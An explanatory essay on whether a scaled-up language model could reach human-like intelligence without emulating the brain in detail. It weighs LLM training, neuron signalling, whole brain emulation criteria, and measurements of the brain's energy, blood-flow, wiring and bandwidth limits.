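# Whether a scaled-up language model could reach human-like intelligence without a detailed model of the brain

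## What the question asks

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells with some 100 trillion connections between them. The two have little in common inside, but both can hold a conversation, write a story or work through a mathematical problem. Neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a larger language model, built in much the same way, could reach human-like intelligence, or whether that would take a computer model that reproduces the brain in detail.

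Developers scale a language model by adding parameters, data and computation while keeping the method largely the same. People who expect scaling to be enough point out that brains evolved under tight limits on energy, blood supply, volume and signalling, and suspect that much of the brain's detail exists only to cope with those limits. Their opponents point to things brains do that current language models do badly or not at all, such as learning from little data and retaining what they learn.

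### How a language model is built

Building a language model starts with a great deal of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, units a little shorter on average than an English word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through a stack of layers. Much of the work in a layer falls to simple units, which multiply each incoming number by a weight, add up the products and pass on a simple function of the sum:

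$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has many billions of them. Attention, another part of each layer, lets the calculation at one point in the text use information from earlier tokens. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are no better than chance. If the training text reads "She filled the kettle and made a pot of tea", the model might see everything before the last word and give "tea" a probability of 0.02. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. Here it is about 3.9, and it would be about 0.7 if the model had given "tea" a probability of 0.5. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards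 through the layers to calculate how the error would change if each parameter moved a little. Every parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats with more text. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons's 2025 introduction for lay readers, describes the same loop and adds that predictions improve as developers scale it up. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or facts about tea, but the model can learn them because they help it predict the next token.

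A network trained only to predict the next token can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They give it examples of good replies, ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a second network to predict those preferences, and use that network's scores as rewards. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer. Training then makes replies like those that earned high rewards more likely. Alan Turing described machines that learn from rewards and punishments in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil can receive. A language model gets most of its other information from next-token prediction.

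After a developer releases the model, its parameters normally stay fixed, so conversations with users don't change them. If a user tells the model something new, it can use that information as long as the remark remains in the context window, the text a model can use at one time.

### How a brain signals

A nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals mostly through branches called dendrites. Other neurons release molecules called neurotransmitters into the narrow gap at a junction called a synapse, and these molecules either excite the receiving cell or inhibit it. If the cell is excited enough, it fires, sending a sharp burst of electricity called a spike down its long fibre, the axon. The spike triggers the release of neurotransmitters at the far end.

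Nearly everything around that common mechanism varies, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* gives some examples. Some neurons pass electrical current to each other directly. One neuron in a maggot has 130 inputs and 200 outputs and fires more the further the body stretches, so its signal is graded rather than a simple yes or no. Neuromodulators, slower chemical signals that spread across whole regions, change how circuits behave over seconds to minutes. Brains also learn in large part by changing their synapses. The psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out in 1949 that pathways strengthen with use and weaken without it. A language model's nearest equivalent to the strength of a synapse is a parameter, but synapses keep changing throughout life.

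The artificial unit descends from a deliberately simplified model of the neuron. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a neuron either fires or does not; that a fixed number of active synapses makes it fire, regardless of their position on the cell; that the only significant delay occurs at synapses; that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing; and that the network's structure never changes. They proved that logic can describe the behaviour of any such net, and that any logical expression of a suitable kind describes the behaviour of some net. They also showed that the choice between several rival assumptions about real neurons does not affect what nets can do. For any net that obeys one assumption, another net obeys its rival and gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time.

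McCulloch and Pitts could replace even a net that learns with an imaginary net whose connections are fixed. They wrote that this formal equivalence was not "a factual explanation", and they took real learning to be an enduring change that survives sleep, anaesthesia and coma. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that the framework is "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. He may well be right, but that would not settle whether the simplified neuron is a good component for a machine.

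### From no biology to faithful emulation

In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held a workshop on copying a whole human brain into software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the discussions into a roadmap, and later researchers took over its vocabulary. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them. Their strict version starts from a system whose internal state $x$ changes by a rule $f$ under inputs $I$ and produces outputs $O$ by a rule $g$:

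$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A second system, with its own state and its own rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the original if its outputs match the original's within a tolerance when both start from matching states and receive the same inputs. It emulates the original if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. No brain model could quite meet this standard, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

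The definition can be applied only once someone has chosen a level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11, from high-level modules of information processing down to quantum interactions. Level 3 tracks the average activity of groups of neurons; level 4 adds individual spikes; level 5 adds ion channels and voltages within parts of a cell; level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. In an informal poll, workshop participants leaned towards levels 4 to 6 as what a brain emulation would need, though two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. The group was small, and the poll concerned copying a brain, which may require more detail than intelligence does.

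Choosing how much detail to include in a brain emulation assumes scale separation, meaning that at some level the larger processes no longer depend on the details of the smaller ones. A physicist can predict how a laser beam grows and decays without following single atoms, but turbulent fluids have no such cut-off. If brains turned out to be like turbulence, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

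Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, turned the contrast between simulation and emulation into a graded set of criteria. The plainer version in Schons's guide runs as follows, lightly reworded:

| Property | Simulation, such as an LLM | Simple, inspired by biology | Complex, guided by biology | Faithful emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Tiny circuit or no brain | One brain area | Most or all of the brain | Whole brain with a virtual body |
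| Wiring | Random connections | Simple rules | Complex rules | Wiring diagram of real tissue |
| Neurons | Undefined units | Units without spikes | Spiking point neurons | Spiking neurons in several compartments |
| Change in connections | None | Short-term | Medium-term | Full growth and pruning |
| Timing | No time steps | Hundreds of milliseconds | Tens of milliseconds | Milliseconds or less |
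| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory | Various neuron subtypes | Diverse neurons and other cells |
| Neuromodulators | None | One | Several | Interacting systems with feedback |

A point neuron adds up its inputs at a single point and ignores the cell's shape. A neuron in several compartments has separate sections, each with its own electrical state. In the entries for language models, "random connections" means that the wiring does not come from any brain, though a trained model's weights are not random. The absence of change in those entries refers to the model after training. Schons also allows for a "complete" emulation beyond the last column, with as much further detail as anyone likes.

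The standard for a "faithful" brain model is a convention, as Schons admits, and it varies between sources. Schons requires timing in milliseconds in his guide, while Zanichelli and colleagues set the minimum at microseconds. No present brain model meets either standard. It is more useful for the argument that the seven properties can vary separately. An engineer could build a network whose connections keep changing as it works, but which has only one type of unit, no spikes and no neuromodulators. Such a network would be neither a present-day language model nor an emulation.

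### Algorithm and implementation

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what steps it follows, and what physical parts carry out those steps. The steps are the algorithm, and the physical parts are the implementation. For example, a child adds two numbers column by column and carries the tens. A machine with toothed brass wheels can follow the same steps, so it has the same algorithm but a different implementation. An electronic chip adds in binary, using different steps, and gets the same sum.

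In 1950, Turing argued that anyone looking for real similarities between computers and nervous systems should look for "mathematical analogies of function". People made much of the fact that both run on electricity, but Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a universal computer, was to use only wheels and cards. He concluded that electricity could not matter to the theory.

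In these terms, the dispute is about which features of the brain belong to its algorithm and which only to its implementation, and anatomy alone does not show which are which. For example, a neuromodulator is a molecule, which seems like implementation, but its effect, such as a change in how readily a whole region learns, could be a step in the algorithm. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, holds roughly this view. He told Quanta Magazine that artificial networks would benefit from biological detail but do not need the chemistry, because programmers can translate what the molecules do into rules.

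### Three readings of "human-like"

"Human-like intelligence" can mean matching what people do (performance), how they learn to do it (learning) or how their brains work when they do it (mechanism). Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can reproduce the author's style and opinions convincingly, so it matches performance within the range of the diary. It does not match learning, because the author learned to write through years of talk, schooling and experience, while training adjusted the model's parameters to fit text. It does not match mechanism either. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the author's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

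This is a thought experiment, and further training might resolve the problem of the invented memory by teaching a model to admit ignorance. The stronger point is that a diary holds far less information than it would take to specify its writer's brain, and no amount of training on the diary can supply the rest.

Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which, tests only performance. Turing acknowledged the objection that machines might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway. He also accepted that a digital computer differs from a continuous machine such as the nervous system, but argued that the interrogator could not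 exploit the difference. Matching people's performance may even mean making similar mistakes. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the hidden player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives 105621, which is 100 too low.

The readings overlap. People can learn a new job over several months, so a system that couldn't would fall short on performance as well as on learning, provided the test lasted long enough. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore count the span over which a system learns, from seconds to years, among its observable outputs. If "mechanism" means physical parts, the answer is almost obviously no, because a language model has no cells. If it means the algorithm, the question can only be answered with evidence from inside both the model and the brain.

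### "Unnecessary" and "sufficient"

People in this debate often make two claims together. The first is that a system could reach human-like intelligence without the brain's detail. The second is that today's language models would reach it if scaled up. The second claim implies the first, because language models contain almost none of that detail, but the first does not imply the second. Human-like intelligence might not need ion channels, spikes or varied cell types, for example, but might need connections that keep changing during use. In that case, a scaled-up language model with fixed parameters would fall short even though such detail was unnecessary.

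Researchers have proposed other simple designs that neither scale up a language model nor require a map of anyone's brain. In preliminary work from 2024, Ramaswamy's team found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons were programmed to fire at different rates. The team has since theorised that signals modelled on neuromodulators would help networks learn continuously. Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it, with an experimenter trying out one child-machine after another.

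The two claims therefore need different evidence. A language model's failure on a test is evidence against sufficiency, but it leaves open whether the remedy is biological detail, a different simple design or more scale. Good performance by a network without spikes is some evidence that spikes are unnecessary, at least for that task, but it does not show how far language models will go. A working brain emulation would not show that its detail was needed. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that the first emulations might have to include more detail than later ones, because researchers would not yet know from experience which parts they could leave out.

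## Measurements of the brain's physical limits

If much of the brain's detail exists only to cope with physical limits, it matters how tight those limits are. Researchers can measure some of them directly, such as how much glucose a brain burns. They have to calculate others from measurements of people, rats or fossils, and the results can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### Energy

The adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, according to the paper *The restless brain*. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, cites a typical consumption of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute, which releases energy at about 20 watts. A mental task often adds less than 5% to the brain's energy use.

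Cells use the energy in glucose to make a molecule called ATP, which powers most of their work. Neurons use much of their ATP to run pumps in the cell membrane. A neuron can signal because these pumps keep most sodium ions outside it and most potassium ions inside. Every spike or synaptic signal lets some of these ions through, and the pumps push them back. The pumps have to run even in a silent neuron, because its membrane leaks. Every neuron also uses energy to keep rebuilding its own structure.

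Estimates of the share of the brain's energy that goes to signalling range from about half to four-fifths. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, put it at about half. They measured upkeep by blocking one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and recording how oxygen consumption changed. Renewing the cell's internal skeleton and making fats used a lot of energy, while making proteins used little. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives nearly 75% for signalling in grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most synapses, and *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* implies about 80%. The estimates probably differ partly because the ion pumping in a silent neuron can be defined as signalling or as upkeep. In Lennie's estimate for the human cortex, that pumping takes 38% of the energy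 and spikes take 13%.

Lennie wanted to know how many neurons in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, could be active at the same time. He adjusted Attwell and Laughlin's 2001 calculations of energy use in rat neurons to account for the longer branches and more numerous synapses of human neurons. By his estimate, a human spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, including 2.2 billion for pumping ions. The cells that receive the signal use 52% of the energy, and sending the spike along the axon uses another 33%.

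Next he worked out what the cortex can afford. Its glucose consumption yields about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. About half of them power the ion pumps, and most of that half goes to keeping silent cells ready to fire. That leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ a minute for spikes, to be shared among 19 billion neurons, so the average firing rate $f$ is

$$f = \frac{3.9 \times 10^{20}}{60 \times (1.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{9})} \approx 0.16 \text{ spikes per second}$$

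or about one spike every six seconds. Lennie also estimated that the neocortex takes 44% of the brain's energy, which is about 8.8 watts. On that basis one spike costs about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, and multiplying by the number of neurons and the firing rate gives the power that spikes would need:

| Average spikes per second | Power for spikes | Power for the whole neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1.0 W | 8.8 W |
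| 1 | 6.5 W | 14 W |
| 10 | 65 W | 73 W |

If its neurons fired 1 spike a second, the neocortex would need about 60% more energy than it gets. At 10 spikes a second, it would use more than three times as much energy as the entire brain does now.

Single neurons can fire faster than this. In monkeys performing a task, some briefly reach 100 spikes a second. But if a strong signal means 10 spikes within a fifth of a second, the energy supply allows only 1 in 312 cortical neurons to send one at any moment, and all the others would have to stay silent.

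The figure of 0.16 is much less certain than it looks. If the pumps took 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the rate would fall to 0.02, and if they took 60%, it would rise to 0.30. The highest published value for glucose consumption would give 0.51. Lennie also chose generous values for several inputs and got 0.94. Later research has also lowered the estimate of how much energy a spike uses. Attwell and Laughlin had based their estimate on squid axons, and *Synapses* explains that vertebrate axons waste less sodium. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* puts the sodium that enters during a spike at only 25% above the theoretical minimum, though it adds that the old energy budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle material at synapses.

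These corrections change Lennie's result less than one might expect. Even if spikes travelled along axons without using any energy, his average would rise only to about 0.24 spikes a second. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, concludes from his analysis that average rates much above 1 a second are unlikely, which seems fair. Nobody knows the true average to within a factor of several, but the cortex as a whole could not sustain an average anywhere near 10 spikes a second.

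### Blood supply

The brain stores almost no fuel and cannot do without oxygen, so it depends on a constant flow of blood. Total flow changes little between rest, hard thinking, exercise and sleep. Vessels can send more blood to a busy region, and glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich flickering scene. But vessels cannot send more blood everywhere at once without raising the total. Lennie estimated that if 3% of the neurons in active regions fired strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at a time. In practice, brains work within a nearly fixed supply, though the vessels might be able to carry more, since the body may simply regulate flow to that level.

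Fossils give some idea of how that supply changed as human brains grew. Nearly all the blood for the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, arrives through two internal carotid arteries, each of which passes snugly through an opening in the base of the skull. Seymour, Bosiocic and Snelling (2016), in *Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain increased faster*, measured these openings in 35 fossils and casts from 12 species, covering about 3 million years. They subtracted an estimate for the thickness of the artery wall and then calculated the flow $Q$ through one artery from its inner radius $r$:

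$$Q = \frac{\tau \pi r^3}{4\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the viscosity of blood, and $\tau$ is the friction of the flowing blood against the artery wall, estimated from body mass. The method relies on arteries adapting to lasting changes in flow by widening or narrowing until the friction is close to its old level. In an experiment that cut the flow in a neck artery of rats by 35%, the artery shrank over several weeks to within 11% of the predicted radius.

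The largest brains in the sample had 3.5 times the volume of the smallest and 6 times the calculated blood flow, so each cubic centimetre received about 1.7 times as much blood. Seymour and colleagues suggest that later species had more synapses per neuron, or more active synapses.

The method has several weaknesses. Its formula cubes the artery's radius, which magnifies errors, so a radius 10% too large gives a flow 33% too high. The size of the bony canal seems to be a reasonable guide to the size of the artery, since *Plasticity of the bony carotid canal and its clinical use* reports that the canal can narrow even in adults when the artery inside it does. But artery size is a poorer guide to flow. *Correlation of internal carotid artery diameter and carotid flow with asymmetry* found that, in living people, diameter accounted for only about 24% of the variation in flow. This weak relation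 within one species does not invalidate the comparison between species, because a small-brained ancestor and a modern human differ far more than two people do. However, several of the fossil species were represented by only one skull.

In *Correction to ‘Fossil skulls reveal that blood flow rate to the brain’* (2017), Seymour and colleagues explained that three of their casts were teaching models rather than casts of fossils, with details partly invented by artists. One reproduced a skeleton whose skull base, including the carotid openings, has never been found. They had also assigned a *Homo sapiens* cast to the Neanderthals. Without the three casts, blood flow still rose faster than brain volume, in proportion to volume raised to the power 1.45, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.42. A power of 1 would mean that flow kept pace with volume, and the interval only just excludes it. The team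 now warns against drawing conclusions about any single species.

### Wiring, distance and volume

A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds about 40,000 neurons, 700 million synapses, 4 kilometres of axon and 400 metres of dendrite. At the average diameters Lennie gives, the axons fill about 28% of that volume and the dendrites about 25%. This rough calculation suggests that more than half of the cortex is wiring. White matter, which lies below the cortex, consists of bundles of axons that link distant regions. Most of these axons are wrapped in a fatty sheath called myelin. White matter makes up about half of the human brain, according to *Making BREAD*, a paper on what AI could borrow from biology.

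Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more space. In a bare axon, speed grows roughly with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes a fibre four times as thick, which fills 16 times the volume. If all the axons in that cubic millimetre were four times as thick, they alone would need about 4.5 cubic millimetres. Myelin speeds up signals using less space than thickening the axon would. A signal would take a tenth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of brain at 1 metre a second, and a hundredth of a second at 10 metres a second. Brains also save wiring by keeping most connections short, yet any two neurons are only a few connections apart.

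A bigger skull would relieve the crowding, but it would also lengthen the distances within the brain. Birth limits skull size too, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, although much of the brain's growth comes after birth. Larger brains also need more energy. Human neurons have longer branches than a rat's, and Lennie estimates that each of their spikes uses 3.3 times as much energy. Yet human cortex uses only about a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex, which implies that far fewer of its neurons are active at once. This is consistent with the fossil evidence, which compares humans with their ancestors.

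### Bandwidth

The eye takes in far more information than it passes on. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measure both in bits, where a bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensing cells, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve has about a million axons. Strong stimuli can drive them at an average of 50 spikes a second, and each spike carries about 2 bits. This gives the nerve a capacity of about 100 million bits a second, which Zheng and Meister treat as an upper limit. The retina therefore compresses the signal at least tenfold before it leaves the eye.

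They then estimate how much information people's behaviour contains. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit on average, so the typist delivers about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability, since their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters.

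Slow fingers do not explain the result, because rates are also low when people only have to memorise. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Memory champions who study strings of binary digits take in about 5 bits a second, and one who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18. The more recent *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for people pointing with a mouse.

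Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second is a round number for a wide range of estimates. Those they list run from about 5 bits a second to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with speech at 39. They argue that this spread hardly matters, because the senses take in about a billion bits a second, so the gap to be explained is a factor of 100 million.

Critics have mostly accepted the arithmetic but questioned what the estimate includes. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate leaves out so much because the rate covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, so pressing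 a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not.

Sauerbrei's objection is a good one because the ratio compares two different things. The billion bits include everything the sense organs could carry, whereas the 10 bits include only what is relevant to the task. The low output rate shows that people choose slowly among possible actions, but it cannot show that the brain does little work in choosing. A juror who says "guilty" conveys one bit, even after weighing three weeks of evidence.

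Zheng and Meister ask why such slow behaviour needs billions of neurons. They doubt that unreliable cells are the reason, since a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as well as the monkey can. They also find little sign of spare copies, since in the primate retina just one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field. They attribute much of the gap to people pursuing one train of thought at a time while their senses work in parallel. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. One explanation Zheng and Meister discuss is that early nervous systems evolved to steer a body, which can only be in one place at a time.

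They also write that a single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person. They assume that a neuron fires a few spikes a second and cite Lennie, whose estimate is much lower, at 0.16. At that rate and 2 bits a spike, the average neuron would transmit about 0.3 bits a second. The cortex's 19 billion neurons together would still transmit far more than a whole person does, so the lower estimate does not resolve the puzzle.

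### The same limits in a data centre

The data centre chips that run language models also need power, and nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat that the building has to remove. Operators with enough money and time can add power lines, cooling and buildings. An animal has to find food for its brain every day, and its blood has to both deliver the fuel and carry away the heat.

Moving data takes a lot of energy in both brains and computers. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip takes about 20 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules each), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. By Lennie's estimate, a spike uses about a quarter as much energy as that fetch, and it reaches thousands of synapses. A spike and a number are not equivalent units, so the comparison gives only a rough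 idea of how energy-efficient brains are. Synapses also store information where they process signals, which avoids some of the movement of data between memory and processor.

Distance is a problem for chips too, although their signals travel millions of times faster than a spike. A processor that runs at 2 billion cycles a second completes a cycle in half a nanosecond, and light travels only 15 centimetres in that time. Designers therefore keep parts that exchange a lot of data close together, much as the brain does with its neurons. They have more freedom over size, because a data centre isn't limited to the volume of a skull.

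The 10-bit limit has no obvious counterpart in a data centre. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second, each about four characters long, produces about 200 bits a second when counted in the same way as the typist's output, and an operator can run many copies at once. This comparison measures only speed, not the quality of what the model writes.

### Whether coping with limits produced intelligence

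Evidence that brains faced a physical limit does not show whether coping with it made them intelligent. For example, Lennie cites calculations in which the most energy-efficient code has between 1% and 4% of the neurons in a group active at once. The measured firing rate would be the same whether such sparse firing only saves energy or whether representing each thing with few active neurons also helps a brain learn or keep memories apart. In the first case, a machine with plenty of power could do without sparse firing, but in the second it might need something similar.

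Attention can also be seen as either part of a working solution or a defect. Lennie suggests that it helps allocate scarce energy, while Zheng and Meister call the need to follow one conversation at a time "a deplorable bug, not a feature".

In the fossil record, blood flow and brain volume rose together over millions of years, but a dozen data points cannot show whether a richer blood supply made new abilities possible or only supplied the energy they needed. To find out whether a limit shaped the result, researchers have to impose it on one of two similar systems and compare them.

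## The theoretical argument that the brain's limits are not requirements

Tight physical limits shaped the brain, but a machine that does the same work may not need to share the results. The argument for leaving out much of the brain's detail has four steps:

1. Natural selection optimised brains under tight limits on energy, blood supply, volume and signalling.
2. Many of the brain's features exist to cope with those limits.
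3. Machines do not face the same limits.
4. A machine can therefore leave those features out and still reach human-like intelligence.

Even if every step holds, a scaled-up language model might still lack something else that matters.

### Testing the steps

Measurements support the claim that brains evolved under tight limits, but the claim that they are optimised needs qualifying. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is not always clearer thinking, and it works through small changes to an existing design. The 2017 essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues from this that human thinking is only the best design evolution could easily reach, and that engineers could do much better. For example, smaller, more densely packed neurons seem to process complex information better, but neurons in the cortex are already close to the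 size at which random openings of their ion channels would make them misfire. In a social species, an individual can also do well by being likeable and relying on cleverer companions.

The essay was a reply to two sceptics about superhuman machines, the writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Hoel had argued that improving one mental ability tends to impair others, and he cited savants, people with one extraordinary skill and serious difficulties elsewhere. The essay answers that in most people mental abilities rise and fall together, and that many trade-offs come from having a body. This is a good reason to doubt that people are as intelligent as anything can be, but a weaker reason to think the brain's features are dispensable, because whatever stops brains from improving need not be what makes them work. For example, people might be more intelligent if birth did not limit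 the size of a baby's head, but that would not show that a brain of the present size could work without neuromodulators.

It is also hard to tell which of the brain's features exist only to cope with limits. Signals often fail to cross a synapse, which seems to result from using tiny parts that need few resources. Engineers use a similar kind of failure in a technique called dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step of training. This stops the network from relying too heavily on any one unit and helps it handle examples it has not seen. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, a 2025 essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, lists dropout among the AI techniques that neuroscience inspired, with synaptic failure as its biological counterpart. Engineers were not forced to adopt dropout by a shortage of energy or space,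 so unreliable synapses may help brains learn as well as save resources.

Machines escape some of the brain's limits, including its slow speed. A person can recognise a complex scene in between a tenth of a second and a second. Each stage of processing in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, because neurons have to gather a few spikes and pass the result on. That leaves time for only 10 to 100 stages in sequence. A chip running at a billion cycles a second completes 100 million cycles in a tenth of a second. Engineers can therefore use methods with more sequential steps than a brain could finish in time, so a machine might solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Other limits, such as the energy needed to move data, also apply to chips.

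The argument justifies leaving out a brain feature only if the feature does nothing except cope with a limit that machines don't have. Myelin probably qualifies, because it speeds up nerve signals and a chip's signals are already fast. Lifelong change in synapses probably doesn't qualify, because no shortage of energy or space obviously explains it, and rebuilding synapses uses energy. The argument therefore gives no reason to leave out lifelong change, although today's language models mostly do without it.

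### Birds and aeroplanes

People often illustrate the argument with flight. In the version from Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain may not be such a great model* (2020), aeroplanes fly although they look little like birds. A bird has to grow its wings from living tissue, and it gets both lift and thrust by flapping them. An aeroplane has rigid wings for lift and engines for thrust. Engineers could do without feathers and flapping because they had a theory of what a wing has to do. The lift $L$ on a wing is

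$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 S C_L$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the area of the wing, and $C_L$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The same formula covers a gliding gull and an airliner. Feathers matter to it only through their effect on the wing's shape and area.

The comparison also shows that when fuel is cheap and plentiful, engineers have little reason to copy a bird's efficiency. Birds travel a long way on little food, while airliners burn huge amounts of fuel and cross the Atlantic faster than any bird.

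Flight has an agreed measure, though, and intelligence does not. Anyone can see whether a machine is in the air, and instruments can record how far and how fast it goes. For intelligence, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general measure in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system under test, $\mu$ is an environment, $V$ is the system's expected reward in that environment, and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The formula has no term for the energy or computation the system uses.

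François Chollet, another AI researcher, argued in 2019 for measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. A machine that has played a million practice games gets full credit for its play under Legg and Hutter's measure, but much less under Chollet's. Two people who agree about everything a machine did can therefore still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

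Researchers also have no equivalent of the lift formula for intelligence. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, they want principles that hold in both tissue and silicon but have only "a muddle of details". Without such principles, nobody can work out in advance which parts of the brain are essential, like the shape of a wing, and which are incidental, like feathers. Engineers could also look for what insects, bats and birds had in common, since each evolved flight separately, but researchers can't make the same comparison for human-level intelligence because only one living species has it.

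An aeroplane can stay in the air, but it cannot do most of what a bird does, such as land on a twig, find its own food or heal a damaged wing. Human-like intelligence covers such a wide range of abilities that it may be more like everything a bird does than like flight alone.

### Machines that owe little to the brain

Supporters of scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. In 1997, for example, a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, whereas many researchers had tried to program in the way strong players think. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) calls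 Sutton's essay the most programmatic statement of the case for relying on computation, but argues against that case.

Sutton's lesson generalises from past successes in areas such as games, speech recognition and vision, so it is most convincing for similar problems. It also leaves open which general method will succeed. Artificial neural networks, one such method, began as a simplified model of the brain. Language models fit the lesson only partly, because they depend on text in which people have recorded much of what they know, as well as on huge amounts of computation.

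The Transmitter gives a more recent example, the transformer, which is the network design behind almost all current language models. About ten years ago, researchers working on speech and language favoured recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another, somewhat as neurons do. These networks carried information about earlier words in their internal state. They were hard to train on long passages because the error signal could fade away or grow out of control as it travelled back through every earlier step.

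The transformer, introduced in 2017, drops those feedback connections. It receives all the earlier tokens at once, with numbers that mark each token's position. After producing a new token, it adds that token to the input and calculates again. Its attention mechanism multiplies one set of activity levels by another, which would be awkward to do with neurons. It also has no internal clock, so a language model asked to wait 10 seconds before naming the capital of Canada cannot do so without other software.

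The transformer's success is good evidence that a network can handle language without feedback connections or continuous internal activity. But *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of that success to a match between the calculations the transformer needs and what graphics chips do best, which is multiplying large tables of numbers. Some of its features may therefore exist to suit the limits of chips, just as some of the brain's exist to suit the limits of blood and tissue. The transformer's high energy consumption is one reason AI researchers are looking at recurrent designs again, though The Transmitter adds that many of the newer ones are not realistic models of neural circuits either.

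### Whether cells are easier to replace than brains

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* that copying the brain may be the easier route to human-level intelligence. Ordinary AI needs a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, while a brain emulation needs substitutes only for brain cells, which receive signals, change their internal state and send signals on. These substitutes can leave out most of a cell's machinery, such as the parts that let it reproduce or defend itself. If cells turn out to be simple to model, researchers can also scan brains in less detail and run the emulation on smaller computers.

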